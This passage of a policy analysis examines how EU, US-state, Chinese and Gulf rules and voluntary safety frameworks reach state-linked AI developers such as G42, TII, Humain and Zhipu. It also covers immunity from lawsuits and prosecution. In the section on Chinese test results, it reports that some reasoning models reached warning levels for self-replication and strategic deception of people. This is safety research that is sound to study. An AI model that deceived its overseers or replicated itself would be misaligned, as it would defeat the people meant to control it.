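The EU AI Act's exclusion for military, defence and national security work depends on what a system is used for. *Recital 24*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu), applies the exclusion to public and private entities alike, so a private defence contractor can qualify, and state ownership alone doesn't exempt a company that sells to banks. The use must also be exclusively military or security-related, so a developer can't exempt a commercial product by selling a copy to an army.

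The exclusion refers to AI systems, meaning finished applications, while the 10^25 threshold applies to the models inside them. A provider that sold a large model in Europe would therefore struggle to argue that a defence contract exempted the model.

A second exclusion covers foreign public authorities, but only when they use AI systems under international agreements for law enforcement and judicial cooperation, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. An Emirati police force exchanging evidence with a European one might qualify if it adequately protects people's rights. G42 would not, because it is a company, and neither would TII when it publishes a Falcon model.

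The biggest gap is research, because the Act does not cover development before a model reaches the market, as the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains. A developer planning a European release must still notify the Commission during training if it expects to cross the threshold, but one that never intends to release the model in Europe has no obligations to the Commission, however capable the model is.

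The Act therefore covers a state-owned provider that sells in Europe or releases a model there for anyone to download, but not one that serves only its own government at home. This limit is reasonable because the law protects the European market, but a model used only within a foreign government could still help someone attack a European power grid.

### The Commission's new powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a provider to reduce risks and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as an escalating sequence that begins with requests for information. In September, Commission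 spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They show that it expects providers to have checked whether their models pose systemic risk and to have appointed a representative, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, would not tell Euractiv who received them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). No public record shows that a Gulf or Chinese developer has received a request.

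The Commission may have started with the companies whose models had caused trouble. It also has few people for the work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The staff can download and test an open model without its developer's cooperation, but they need the developer's records to find out how much compute went into it or what the developer knew about its dangers.

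A recall would also affect European companies. Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-design software, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu, and other firms are moving some tasks to Chinese models because they cost less and can run on the firms' own machines. Alibaba would not want to lose this market, but European governments also have a reason to hesitate before closing it.

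### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to a "person" who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not the developer sells it. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires every covered developer to publish a short report when it makes a model available to others, and to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

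California places heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. California's rules therefore reach models that nobody outside the company can use, while the EU's cover such models only if the provider plans a European release.

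State ownership makes the revenue test easier to meet, because affiliates' revenue counts, and affiliates include everyone who controls the developer and every company under the same control. Humain's owner, PIF, also controls the telecoms company stc, which has revenue of about $20 billion a year, so Humain would probably count as large even with no revenue of its own. Zhipu has no controlling state owner, and its 2024 revenue of about $43 million would have left it far below the threshold.

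Developers below the threshold still have duties under SB 53, but the act provides civil penalties only for large developers. A laboratory like Zhipu could in theory train a model using more than 10^26 operations, fail to report a serious incident and owe California no civil penalty under the act. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

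New York copied much of this in its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act has the same compute threshold and revenue test, but it allows only 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million after a first violation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with a similar law.

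The two states differ in how clearly they define a developer. California's SB 53 does not define "person" in its AI provisions. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines the term with a list of companies, corporations and several other forms, ending with "any other nongovernmental organization". The word "other" suggests that everything on the list is nongovernmental, so TII could argue that it is part of a government and therefore not a person. Humain's argument would be weaker, because it is a company and the list names companies without mentioning ownership.

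Neither law exempts the work of foreign governments. Both exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk, but this means the US government. New York also exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state, which would not cover MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi.

Geography is a bigger obstacle to applying these laws than state ownership. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. California's SB 53 has no such clause, but a court would probably require some connection with California before penalizing a foreign company. A Gulf firm can easily create that connection. In 2023, for example, G42 and its partners trained Jais on a supercomputer in Santa Clara, California. Jais was far too small for SB 53 to cover, but a frontier model trained there would give California a strong claim to jurisdiction.

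### New York's question about owners

Of the three, only New York requires large developers to disclose their owners. From January, a privately held developer must file a statement naming everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 per cent of it or did so in the previous five years. For a publicly traded developer, the threshold is 50 per cent.

If the law applied to G42, the company would have to name every owner with a large enough stake, which could include Mubadala, Microsoft, Silver Lake and Sheikh Tahnoon, or whoever holds the shares for him. It would not have to give the percentages unless the state's new AI office asked for them. Even so, the disclosure would be firmer evidence of who owns G42 than the press reports outsiders rely on now.

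The same rule would reveal much less about DeepSeek. Several state investors share a stake of about 5 per cent, so none of them would reach the threshold alone. DeepSeek could list Liang Wenfeng and the partnership he manages without naming any state body. Zhipu would probably have no owner to report, because its shares trade in Hong Kong and its founders share control. The form works best where a state openly holds a large block of shares, as PIF does at Humain. It does not cover appointments, loans or compulsion.

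### Washington's voluntary testing

The United States has no federal law requiring developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. The order does not oblige G42 or DeepSeek to do anything, and neither appears to have announced that it will take part.

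Washington has found ways to bind American developers without such a law. According to Huxiu, it imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models in June, and Fable 5 briefly went offline worldwide. A company in San Francisco has to obey such an order immediately, but a Beijing laboratory that trained its own model on Chinese chips would have much less reason to comply.

The US government could use chip approvals to extend safety testing to the Gulf. When G42's approval comes up for renewal in April 2027, BIS could require the company to submit each frontier model for testing. The July 2026 rule doesn't require this, but it would be a natural extension of Washington's existing leverage, and Abu Dhabi might accept it more readily than American inspectors in its ministries. G42 would be giving a foreign government early access to its best models, though, so it would probably want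 assurances about who else could see them.

Congress may also replace the state laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A House draft from June would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that federal officials have opposed state regulation of frontier models. For state-linked firms, the Senate draft would be stricter than California law if the blocking power covered foreign models offered in the United States. The House draft could suspend New York's ownership disclosure requirement before any Gulf company had filed a disclosure.

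### What China requires of its laboratories

China regulates generative AI mainly as a medium of communication. Under measures in force since August 2023, a developer that offers a chatbot or image generator to the public in mainland China must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion. In practice this covers nearly every general chatbot. The measures contain no FLOP threshold, so the need to file depends on how a model is used, regardless of its size.

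Under a technical document that a Chinese standards committee issued in February 2024, the developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions for the assessment. At least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and may refuse no more than 5 per cent of ordinary ones. The first group of listed risks concerns content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. Other listed risks include discrimination and breaches of privacy.

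This is a real safety regime in that failing it can stop a laboratory from launching a model. But a model that gives acceptable answers about Chinese history could still be very good at writing malicious code. The 2024 document mentions long-term dangers such as deception and self-replication but sets no test for them.

The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, shares its staff and leadership with a Communist Party office. It doesn't exempt state-backed laboratories and can be strict with private ones, but it is not independent of the party-state. A fund under it owns a golden share in an Alibaba subsidiary. It would have no authority to stop the army or the intelligence services from using a model.

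Another set of rules can apply earlier, before a model is released. Since December 2023, universities, research institutes and companies doing ethically sensitive research have had to set up ethics committees. Certain projects also need a review by outside experts, including work on algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and on highly autonomous systems where people's safety is at risk. However, each committee belongs to the institution it reviews, and the rules do not mention the amount of compute.

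### Regulators and owners in the Gulf

Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia appears to have a binding law that requires developers to test frontier models for catastrophic risks. The UAE published an AI charter in 2024 with principles on safety, privacy and human oversight, but companies can't be fined for violating them. Its federal data protection law of 2021 is binding, but exempts government data and government bodies that process personal data. A ministry using a G42 model on citizens' records would therefore be exempt from the law most likely to protect those citizens.

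Abu Dhabi created a council in January 2024 to set the emirate's policy on AI and advanced technology. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both the council and G42, so if the council required safety tests, he would lead the body that wrote them. He might well want strict tests, since an unsafe model could embarrass both the company and the state, but nobody outside his authority could make him carry them out.

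The Saudi arrangement is similar. The data authority SDAIA developed the ALLaM models, which Humain now owns. SDAIA also publishes ethics principles for AI and enforces the kingdom's data protection law. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both SDAIA and Humain. An SDAIA official who found a serious fault in ALLaM would be criticising a product that the official's own agency developed and that a company with the same chairman now owns.

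A government can regulate its own companies well. Many countries have state-owned airlines and nuclear plants, and their safety inspectors sometimes ground the planes or shut down the reactors. Those inspectors usually work under a published law, with a separate budget and some protection against dismissal. The Gulf states do not seem to have published such a law for frontier AI yet, so an inspector there would have nothing to enforce.

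### Three models under the same laws

The three invented models below illustrate the gaps. Each is similar to one its developer could plausibly want to build.

| Model | Training compute | EU AI Act | California and New York | Law at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TII releases a Falcon model openly in Europe | 3.6 × 10^25 | Covered, with systemic-risk duties | Below the threshold | Non-binding principles |
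| Humain sells a model only to Gulf ministries | 2 × 10^26 | Not covered | Probably not covered without a local connection | Non-binding principles and data protection law |
| The Beijing Academy keeps a model unreleased | 2 × 10^26 | Not covered | Not covered in practice | Possibly an ethics review, but no public filing |

Suppose TII trains a Falcon model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, then posts it online where Europeans can download it. TII is a provider even though it is a public body, and offering the model for free still places it on the European market. Because training the model takes more than 10^25 operations, TII needs a representative despite the open-source exemption. It must also notify the Commission and assess the model for systemic risk. If TII refuses, the Commission can order it to withdraw the model and ask European hosting services to take the model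 down, but the Commission can't delete copies people have already downloaded.

TII could try to avoid these duties by excluding the EU from its licence, as Tencent has done with some of its Hunyuan models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a European company that put such a model into a product anyway would become the model's provider. The duty to assess the model would then pass from its developer to a company that knows much less about it.

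For the second model, Humain trains for about 66 days on 35,000 processors and sells the result to Saudi and Emirati ministries. It never offers the model in Europe, so the AI Act's rules for models don't apply. The Act can still cover an application run abroad if someone uses its output in the EU. For example, if the Saudi embassy in Paris used Humain's software to screen visa applicants, some of the rules for AI systems might apply, though diplomatic immunity would make them hard to enforce.

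The wording of California's law fits this model better. Humain is a company, its affiliates have ample revenue, and selling to a ministry counts as making the model available to a third party. If Humain trained the model in California, it would probably have to publish a safety framework and report on risks. If it did everything in Saudi Arabia, California would struggle to justify applying its law. The model's strongest protection would then be a term in Humain's contracts with the ministries, if they asked for one.

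The last model belongs to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which trains it for research and does not release it. The EU treats this as work before a market release, so its rules don't apply. China's filing rules don't apply either, because the public can't use the model. The institute's ethics committee might review the project, and outside experts might too if its purpose falls into one of the sensitive categories. SB 53 covers the training of unreleased models in principle, but BAAI has no evident connection with California, and it is unclear whether a public institute would meet the revenue test.

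Export controls would make this model much harder to build, although they were not written to make it safe. BAAI is on the Entity List and can't lawfully buy GB300s. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs roughly 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so at 40 per cent utilisation BAAI would need more than 80,000 of them for three months. If the Chinese government gave it that many, no one would have to tell a foreign safety regulator.

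## What voluntary safety commitments by state-linked labs have produced

Almost no safety law would apply to a model that Humain sold only to Gulf ministries, or to one that the Beijing Academy kept unreleased. The main safeguard would be the developer's own promises. Several state-linked developers have made such promises, and G42's is the most detailed. As written, it compares well with those of American companies.

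### The promise made in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists G42, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) and Zhipu among the signatories. Four more companies joined later.

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the company had to use the framework to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and say what it would do if a model reached one. If nothing could keep the risks below the thresholds, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

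The companies choose their own thresholds and face no penalty for breaking their commitments. The commitments rely instead on outsiders, with a special role for each company's home government. Signatories should take its advice on thresholds "as appropriate" and share with it details too sensitive to publish. Anthropic's home government is separate from the company and may well disagree with it, but G42 could satisfy this part by consulting an office run by its own chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon.

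Officials did little to follow up when the deadline arrived. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* notes that the Paris programme included no follow-up with the companies that had promised frameworks. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories that month and found that ten had not publicly kept every part of the promise. It gave six of them an F. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-minus.

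### Who published a framework

Twelve companies had published a frontier AI safety policy by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. G42 was the only state-linked firm among them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names TII and Zhipu among six signatories that had not published a policy. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight such signatories, apparently because it includes IBM and Samsung.

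One of the three state-linked signatories had published a framework, compared with 11 of the other 17. Three firms are too few to show that state backing explains the difference. Nationality may have mattered more, because the other two Chinese signatories, the privately founded MiniMax and 01.AI, had not published one either.

TII's failure to publish a safety framework matters because it releases its Falcon models for anyone to download, a policy its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, reaffirmed in Seoul. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it if it proves dangerous, but TII cannot recall downloaded copies, so it would have to find the danger before release. TII could argue that Falcon is not a "frontier" model, which the commitments define as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced, but that would justify only a shorter framework, because TII had promised to publish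 one.

Humain did not exist when the companies signed in Seoul, and at the end of 2025 it was not among the twenty signatories or the twelve companies with published frameworks. Its best-documented obligations are still the conditions the United States has placed on its chips.

### What G42's framework requires

G42 (2025) published its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025, a few days before the deadline. METR and SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, helped develop it.

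The framework sets thresholds for two dangers, biological weapons and offensive hacking. A model reaches the biological threshold if it could help someone with only introductory biology experience develop a weapon, or help design new weapons that could do much more damage. It reaches the hacking threshold if it could automate powerful attacks that cause critical damage. G42 may later add thresholds for large-scale manipulation and for systems that make critical decisions unsupervised. Its press release overstates the framework by presenting autonomous decision-making as a risk the thresholds already cover.

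G42 tests a model in up to three steps. It first compares the model's scores on relevant public tests with those of another developer's model that evaluators have judged safely below the threshold. If its own model scores lower, G42 presumes that it is below the threshold too. Otherwise, G42 runs preliminary tests, such as public question sets on biology and hacking. If these can't rule out a dangerous capability, G42 studies the model in more depth, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on selected data) and giving it software tools to see what a determined user could get out of it. Testers may also question the model in Arabic or Hindi if it was built for those languages.

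The framework does not specify what score on any of these tests would count as reaching a threshold, so an outsider with all of G42's results still could not be sure what the company was obliged to do.

G42 must have two sets of protections ready before a model reaches either threshold. Deployment protections, such as filters on questions and answers and a gradual release that starts with trusted users, should prevent misuse. Security protections should stop thieves, including state-sponsored ones, from taking the model's weights. Each set has four levels, and the second is required at both thresholds. G42 has not yet defined the measures for the fourth level.

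If G42 can't achieve the required security for a model, it must pause development of the model's capabilities. If it can't achieve the required deployment protections, it only has to restrict the model's release. Stelling and colleagues argue that G42 should pause development in both cases. G42's distinction makes sense if the danger comes from outside customers, but a restricted release could still leave the model available to a few users chosen by G42 or its owners.

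A four-person Frontier AI Governance Board oversees G42's framework. Its members are G42's general counsel, Martin Edelman, its head of technology risk and two executives responsible for AI ethics and safety. One of those two executives, Andrew Jackson, leads the board. When G42 announced the framework, he was also chief executive of Inception, a G42 company that develops AI products, so he might have to decide whether to hold back something his own company wanted to sell. The board proposes changes to the framework, and G42's executive committee approves them.

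G42 also promises an annual outside audit of whether it follows the framework, an annual outside review of whether the framework is adequate, and an annual public transparency report. Employees can report breaches anonymously. G42 shares more detailed information with the UAE government.

### Signs that G42 has used it

The clearest sign that the framework affected G42's work is the X-Risks Leaderboard, a public platform the company launched alongside it to measure the risks of AI models in hacking, chemistry and biology. The leaderboard shows that G42 built tests, but not whether a particular model reached a threshold or whether the board delayed or changed a release.

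K2 Think, which G42 and MBZUAI released in 2025, would have been an early opportunity to apply the framework. It has only 32 billion parameters, so the first step would probably have cleared it by comparison with a stronger model. A one-page published assessment would have been enough to show outsiders which comparison G42 made.

According to G42's timetable, the framework reached its final phase in February 2026, a year after publication. The company's summary page lists annual transparency reports among its activities but offers only the framework for download, and it does not mention a newer version. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all revised their frameworks since G42 published its own, though Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

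### Chinese pledges and test results

DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, but in December 2024 they were among 17 Chinese companies that joined a domestic pledge to adopt measures such as safety teams, adversarial testing and more transparency. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) interprets the pledge as part of a convergence between the Chinese and Western industries. The Chinese pledge is less demanding, though, because it doesn't commit companies to publishing thresholds at which they would stop.

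Shanghai AI Laboratory, a publicly backed institute, has published more about actual tests. In 2025 it wrote a risk framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework uses "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings. A model that crosses neither is in the green zone and needs only standard precautions, while one in the yellow zone needs stronger protections and special authorisation.

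Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) then applied these categories to recent frontier models in seven risk areas. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or for AI research that escapes human control. Some reasoning models entered the yellow zone for self-replication or for strategic deception, in which a model might mislead people to reach a goal.

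Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) updated five of those areas in February, not including biological and chemical weapons, with harder hacking scenarios and tests of agents that expand their own memory and tools. It also tested ways to reduce the risks. These reports are useful research, and they show that a state-backed institute can publish unwelcome findings about AI models. But testing a model doesn't commit the laboratory to holding it back, and the reports don't show that the laboratory has ever had to hold one back.

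Zhipu published its first framework, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026, about 21 months after the Seoul deadline. Written with Concordia AI, it adapts the Shanghai approach to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer of such a model can't monitor its users, and attackers can undo its safety training with a small number of harmful examples. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend testing a version that skilled attackers have modified, and setting lower danger thresholds than for a model that stays on its developer's servers. Under the framework, developers can release a green-zone model in full, need to restrict or phase the release of a yellow-zone model, and should suspend the release of a red-zone model.

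The document treats the problem seriously but only partly fulfils what Zhipu promised in Seoul. It recommends what developers should do but does not commit Zhipu to doing it. It also warns that well-resourced groups could misuse a model, but does not discuss what a developer should do if its own government asks for an exception.

Zhipu's conduct is more encouraging than its wording. In August 2026 it released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the risk of misuse. Selected security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through Zhipu's servers, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from Zhipu and doesn't say what the evaluations found. But the company did delay releasing weights it wanted to publish, which is better evidence of a working safety process than G42 has offered so far.

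### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework received between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion, and a firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

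| Framework | Overall | Governance | Reducing risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |

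G42 came third overall and second on governance, partly because it promised outside audits. It scored zero for oversight by its board of directors, through which Abu Dhabi's officials can most directly control the company.

SaferAI's researchers disclose that it helped write the G42 framework it assessed. G42 may have scored well partly because its advisers shared SaferAI's idea of a good framework. METR also advised G42, and in its survey of such policies it found all nine common elements in G42's. SaferAI published its reasons for every score, so readers can check for bias, but an assessment by an organisation that had not advised G42 would be more convincing.

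The ranking also leaves out companies that published no framework. Among those that published one, G42's 24 per cent is above the average of about 19 per cent for the eleven private companies. If every signatory without a framework in 2025 counts as zero, the average falls to 8 per cent for the three state-linked signatories and 12 per cent for the other 17. State-linked developers therefore average higher than private ones only if the comparison leaves out TII and Zhipu, which had no framework.

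All these scores measure documents rather than conduct, and private companies break promises too. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without the documentation its framework had led people to expect. A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had kept earlier voluntary pledges unevenly and had done worst on securing model weights. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes companies as moving from general pledges towards specific requirements for testing and release. G42's written framework and Zhipu's staged release both fit that trend, but neither company's framework sets a penalty for ignoring it.

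### An owner who can order compliance or an exception

A state owner could make a safety pledge more credible. A private laboratory that stops work on a dangerous model may lose customers to a rival that carries on, and its investors may not tolerate that for long. Abu Dhabi can afford the loss, and it has shown it can make G42 keep an expensive promise, since the company scrapped its Chinese equipment. Beijing could go further and hold all its laboratories to the same threshold, which would remove much of the competitive pressure on each.

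The same authority lets the owner order an exception. G42's governance board members work for the company, and the framework gives them no evident protection if the chairman overrules them. The promise also covers only G42. When G42 sold its Chinese shares, they went to Lunate, another company that Tahnoon oversees. Abu Dhabi could likewise give TII a project that G42's framework ruled out, and TII had no published framework at the end of 2025.

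Which argument is right probably depends on the danger. No government wants a beginner to be able to make a biological weapon, so Tahnoon has good reason to enforce that threshold. A model that automates attacks on well-defended targets is also dangerous under G42's framework, but an intelligence service would want one, and Tahnoon is responsible for the UAE's security. G42 is therefore likely to keep its pledge more strictly on biology than on hacking. American companies can face similar demands, but they can refuse and go to court, as Anthropic did.

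Publishing a framework doesn't show that a lab's owner will keep to it, because an owner who planned to make exceptions would also be happy to publish one. A refusal by G42 to give a capable hacking model to an Emirati agency that wanted it would be much stronger evidence. An outside auditor could also check whether the agencies' models have the same filters as other users' models and, if not, who approved the difference. Changes to the framework could be revealing too, especially if G42 loosened its hacking threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed the old one.

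## What can be done when a state stands behind the firm

The safety frameworks carry no penalties, so any penalty for a state-linked firm would have to come from outside the firm. An American official who discovered a serious breach could go to the courts, restrict the firm's supply of chips or appeal to its government. State backing complicates each option in a different way.

### Suing a company that a state owns

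The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 (FSIA) generally protects foreign states from civil suits in American courts. It extends the same protection to a state's "agency or instrumentality", which can be a company. To qualify, the company must be legally separate from the state, and must either be an organ of the state or have most of its shares owned by the state. It can't be American or formed under a third country's law.

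The U.S. Supreme Court read the ownership test literally in *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003). Latin American farm workers had sued Dole over injuries from a pesticide, and Dole brought two Israeli chemical companies into the case. Israel had once owned most of both companies, but only through a chain of other companies. The Court held that a state must own a majority of a company's shares directly, however much control it exercises, and must own them when the suit is filed.

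Under this test, it does not matter whether the state makes appointments at the firm, gives it money or can compel it to act. That would be a weakness in export control, but it helps a plaintiff suing the firm, because a firm that fails the test usually cannot claim immunity.

| Developer | Does a state directly own most of it? | Could it be an organ of the state? | Likely position in a civil suit |
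|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Apparently not | Arguable | Probably no immunity |
| Humain | Only if PIF counts as the state itself | Arguable | Possible immunity, except for commercial activity |
| Technology Innovation Institute | It belongs to a government council | Probably | Possible immunity, except for commercial activity |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | It is a non-profit institute | Possibly | Possible immunity, except for commercial activity |
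| DeepSeek | No | Unlikely | No immunity |

Humain passes the ownership test if its owner, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), is part of the Saudi state. It fails if PIF is only an instrumentality, because under *Dole* an instrumentality's subsidiary isn't itself an instrumentality.

If G42 became a Delaware company, it would lose any claim to immunity under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which excludes American companies. Abu Dhabi could strengthen G42's claim by moving most of the company's shares into the emirate's own name before anyone sued.

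Immunity also has exceptions, and the most important for AI firms is commercial activity. As Mayer Brown (2023) explains, courts judge an activity by its nature and disregard its purpose. Selling computing power is commercial even if the buyer is a ministry and the seller wants to strengthen the state. A ministry that used the same computers to read its citizens' messages, however, would be doing something only a government does.

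PIF has already lost an argument over state immunity. It financed LIV Golf, a professional tour that was fighting the older PGA Tour in court, and in 2023 a judge in California ordered PIF to hand over documents and give testimony. Both sides accepted that PIF counted as a foreign state, but its immunity did not extend to the business of running golf tournaments. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *PGA v. LIV* (2023), PIF's money alone was probably not enough to remove its immunity. Someone who sued PIF over Humain's conduct would therefore have to show what PIF itself did.

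The golf case also caused trouble for PIF in England. When PIF bought the football club Newcastle United, it reportedly gave binding assurances that the Saudi state would not control the club, but in California it argued that it was part of that state. A state-linked firm has reason to present itself as private during an acquisition, even if it later claims to be part of the state when sued.

### Prosecuting one

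The Supreme Court held in 2023 that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act does not cover criminal cases (SCOTUSblog's *Turkiye Halk Bankasi A.S. v. United States*). A state-owned defendant can still claim immunity under the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, but two appeals courts have interpreted those rules narrowly.

The 2023 ruling concerned Halkbank, a Turkish state-run bank. In 2019 American prosecutors charged it with helping Iran evade sanctions by secretly moving $20 billion, partly by turning oil revenue into gold and inventing food shipments. Halkbank claimed immunity as a state-owned entity. An appeals court rejected the claim because the bank's conduct was commercial, and in October 2025 the Supreme Court let that decision stand.

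Prosecutors then dropped the case. Under an agreement announced in March 2026, Halkbank paid nothing and admitted no crime. It promised to avoid transactions that benefit Iran and hired an accounting firm, which reported after about 90 days that it had found no breaches. A judge dismissed the charges on 17 June (Reuters, *Judge formally ends US prosecution of Turkey’s Halkbank after Trump deal*, 2026).

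The US government was open about why it dropped the case against Halkbank. Turkey had helped to arrange the 2025 ceasefire between Israel and Hamas. Courthouse News' *US drops case against Turkish bank charged with laundering billions to Iran* quotes a declaration that the State Department considered a commitment to resolve the Halkbank matter an important part of that diplomacy. The ceasefire may well have been worth more than a conviction, but a private bank could not have offered that kind of diplomatic help.

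The United States accused Pangang, a Chinese state-owned metals group, of trying to steal DuPont's process for making a white pigment, which Beijing had named as a priority. In *USA v. Pangang Group Company, Ltd* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that a company has common-law immunity only if it performs functions comparable to those of a state agency. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Ninth Circuit Addresses Common Law Immunity from Criminal Prosecution* (2025) stresses the court's view that state ownership and control are not enough, even where a theft serves a government priority.

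Pangang's trial began on 7 July 2026. Six days later the Justice Department dropped the case and cannot bring the charges again. It gave no explanation. Diplomacy may have been a reason, but Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026) also points to the difficulty of proving decades-old conduct that crossed borders. Pangang had delayed the case for years by arguing that prosecutors had never properly served it with a summons. The engineer accused of obtaining the secrets for Pangang lived in California and was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

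By these standards, DeepSeek would have no immunity if prosecutors charged it with smuggling chips, and neither would G42 or Humain in their ordinary business. The Beijing Academy might have a better argument for immunity if it was doing research that a ministry would otherwise do itself. A Chinese laboratory could also plead, as the vitamin C producers did, that its government required the conduct. In practice, prosecutors are most effective against people and property within their reach, so they have more power over G42's American operations than over an office in Hangzhou.

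### When a firm's act becomes the state's act

Convicting G42 would not make the UAE responsible for the firm's conduct. In 2001, the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out when a state is responsible under international law. Under Article 2, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the conduct must be attributable to the state and must breach one of the state's international obligations.

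Article 4 treats whatever a state's organs do as the state's own acts. These organs include ministries, armies and individual officials acting in an official capacity. Article 5 does the same for companies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only while they are exercising it. The International Law Commission's commentary gives the example of a railway company whose guards have police powers. The state is responsible for the guards' use of those powers, but not for the company's ticket sales.

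Article 8 covers anyone who acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. State ownership of a company alone doesn't meet this test. The state must have used its ownership or control to obtain the particular result. The International Court of Justice applied a demanding test of control to the contras, Nicaraguan rebels whom the United States financed in the 1980s. It held that, despite heavy subsidies and general control, the United States would be responsible for the rebels' abuses only if it had effective control of the operations in which they committed them.

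Sheikh Tahnoon's two positions make this test awkward to apply to G42. If, as national security adviser, he ordered the company to give Huawei access to its chips, Article 4 would attribute the order to the UAE. If he gave the same order as G42's chairman, American lawyers would have to show that he was using the company for the state, and a log of who used the chips wouldn't prove this. The crown prince's positions raise the same difficulty for Humain.

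China's intelligence law places a general duty to help on DeepSeek, which is different from an instruction, so the law does not make everything DeepSeek does an act of the state. A specific request from an intelligence agency would probably meet Article 8, but the law requires DeepSeek to keep such a request secret.

The second requirement may be harder to meet, because a company that violates an export licence breaks American law, not an international obligation of the UAE. The Emirati government did promise to protect American technology in the framework of May 2025, but the public can't tell whether that promise is legally binding. If it is, the UAE would have to stop any breach and make reparation. The United States can stop approving chip sales without establishing any of this.

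### ZTE and the 89-day ban

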